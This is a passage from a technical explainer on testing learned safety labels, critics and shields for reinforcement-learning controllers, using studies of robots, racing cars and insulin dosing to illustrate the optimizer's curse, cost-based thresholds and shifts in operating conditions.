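Testing the labels on a random sample of actions understates the danger, because a controller doesn't choose at random. Suppose a state has 20 unsafe but rewarding actions, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly labelled safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is labelled safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A controller trained for reward will tend to find such an action and repeat it.

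If the errors have a common cause, such as a camera that misses ice, the chance that any of the 20 gets through can be as low as 5%, but then they may all get through together.

The general effect is called the optimizer's curse. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a choice between stopping with a reward of 0 and continuing to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Stopping is better, but a learner may continue because at least one of the noisy estimates is likely to look positive. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, proves that the resulting loss is bounded by the model's errors on only two candidates, the chosen one and the truly best one, so high average accuracy on the others doesn't help.

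*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) showed that giving a critic more candidates to choose from can make the results much worse. A simulated robot generated several action sequences, and a critic picked the one it rated highest. In one group of tasks, the success rate fell from 10.4% with four candidates to 2.0% with eight and 0.6% with 16, while the chosen candidate's apparent advantage over the average doubled. The same critic helped slightly when the robot used it only for small corrections to its usual actions. This critic predicted success, not safety, but a safety critic can fail in the same way.

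*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested safety critics directly by comparing their cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Two established algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training. Rewarding but unsafe actions then look safe, so the controller chooses them, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

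This comparison is a good model for step 3 of the procedure because it uses the controller's own actions. A tester with a simulator can go further by training a second controller that is rewarded only when an accident follows an approved action.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose 1% of 10,000 state-action pairs are unsafe, and the labelling detects 99% of these but also wrongly labels 5% of the safe pairs as unsafe. It then blocks 99 unsafe pairs and 495 safe ones. Although these error rates sound low, 83% of the 594 blocked pairs are blocked needlessly because safe pairs are so much more common.

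Whether this is acceptable depends on the costs. The table compares this setting with a more lenient one, using the earlier damage figures of €4,000 for a fall into the canal and €50 for a fall onto the lawn. It assumes that a needless block costs €5, that each pair comes up once and that every allowed unsafe pair leads to a fall.

| Setting | Unsafe pairs allowed | Safe pairs blocked | Cost, canal | Cost, lawn |
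|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 1 | 495 | €6,475 | €2,525 |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 99 | €40,495 | €995 |

The strict setting is cheaper if a miss costs more than 44 times as much as a needless block.

If the labels are calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows directly from the two costs. Allowing an action with risk p costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a needless block). The two are equal at:

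threshold = cost of a needless block / (cost of a needless block + cost of a miss)

This gives 0.12% for the canal and 9.1% for the lawn. A limit on the risk of a whole run may require a lower threshold.

The calculation has to use the frequencies that the trained controller produces. If the controller takes the one missed pair on 100 runs and falls into the canal each time, those runs alone cost €400,000.

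*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured both kinds of error in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block that was visible only in camera images. The team compared a filter that used the planner's compressed version of the images with one that used a separate network trained on safety labels. They set both filters to allow about 2% of hazardous actions.

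The first filter refused 30.2% of safe actions and the second 16.1%. Tightening the target from 2% to 0.2% raised these figures to 66.8% and 28.0%. The first filter did badly because the planner's compression had dropped the block, so scenes that differed only in the block's position gave the filter practically the same input. It met the 2% target overall, so a tester would have to count each kind of accident separately to find that it allowed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, against 2.9% for the second filter.

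Needless blocks also stopped the planner from reaching some goals. It reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 72% with the second. The 2% guarantee covers only random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the actions the planner chooses for future work.

### Tests under changed conditions

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested learned safety predictions on a small physical racing car. From one camera image, a network estimated the probability that the car would be close enough to the centre of a 20-metre indoor track up to 50 frames later. The network learned from normal driving, and they then tested it on 22,253 frames with four kinds of disturbance. Under normal conditions, its AUROC was 0.944.

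| Condition | AUROC | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.165 |
| Blurred images | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.076 |
| Delayed images | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.127 |

The correction averages the predictions for nine versions of the image, eight of them slightly altered, and then pulls the result towards 50% if the image looks unfamiliar. For example, it might lower a 95% chance of staying safe to 73%. Familiarity is measured by the error a second network makes when compressing and reconstructing the image. The correction also worked for steering faults, because a car with faulty steering soon leaves its usual path and its camera records unfamiliar images. The average calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method.

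The correction makes the network less overconfident but doesn't restore the information lost in the dark, where the AUROC for predictions 50 frames ahead was only 0.547. The average gap of 11.6 percentage points is also far too large to tell a 5% risk from a 15% one. The predictions assume one fixed controller, so a new controller would need a new test.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested finished controllers instead of labels. They used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train controllers that recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each controller on one patient and tested it on nine others over seven simulated days. One algorithm did badly on both the training patients and the unseen ones. The other seven kept blood sugar in the target range 83–89% of the time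 for the training patients, but only 74–78% of the time for the unseen patients.

A shield that predicted each patient's blood sugar recovered much of the loss. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised the time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95.1% for CPO, one of the better algorithms. It hardly helped the eighth algorithm, because it only adjusts the probabilities of the actions the controller proposes. For patients without a pump, it made blood sugar more variable under three algorithms even though time in range improved, so a tester should check more than one measure of safety.

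### Signs of failure

Some faults show up in the logs of a machine in use. If the shield blocks nearly every action, the labels may be correct or may reflect a lack of data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield mostly used its fallback rule before its first update because every action seemed unsafe.

Violations late in a run are often a sign that the shield's horizon is too short. On the same study's gravity task, the final policy had a 47.1% chance of a violation with a six-step horizon and a 4.0% chance with a 100-step horizon. The tester should divide the violations at each step by the number of runs still going, since fewer runs reach the later steps.

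A shield may also intervene too late. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) traces this to learned models that predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds that if the model is wrong, even the corrected action may be unsafe.

When risk rises after retraining, the tester can use a simulator to run the old controller with the new labels and the new controller with the old labels. If only the new controller causes accidents, whichever labels it uses, it has probably learned to take unsafe actions that both sets of labels approve. If both controllers cause accidents only with the new labels, retraining has made the labels worse.

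| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything blocked | Threshold below the lowest achievable risk; too little data; safe and unsafe situations look alike to the shield | Compare cautious and optimistic labels for the same actions |
| Violations clustered late in runs | Horizon too short; small risks adding up; growing prediction errors | Double the horizon and see which labels rise |
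| Risk rising after retraining | Controller exploits wrongly approved actions; labels assume the old policy; training data lack blocked actions | Swap the old and new controllers and labels |
| Interventions too late | Model too optimistic | Compare predicted and actual states just before each intervention |
| One kind of accident dominates | Sensors or compression omit its cause | Test pairs of scenes that differ only in that cause |
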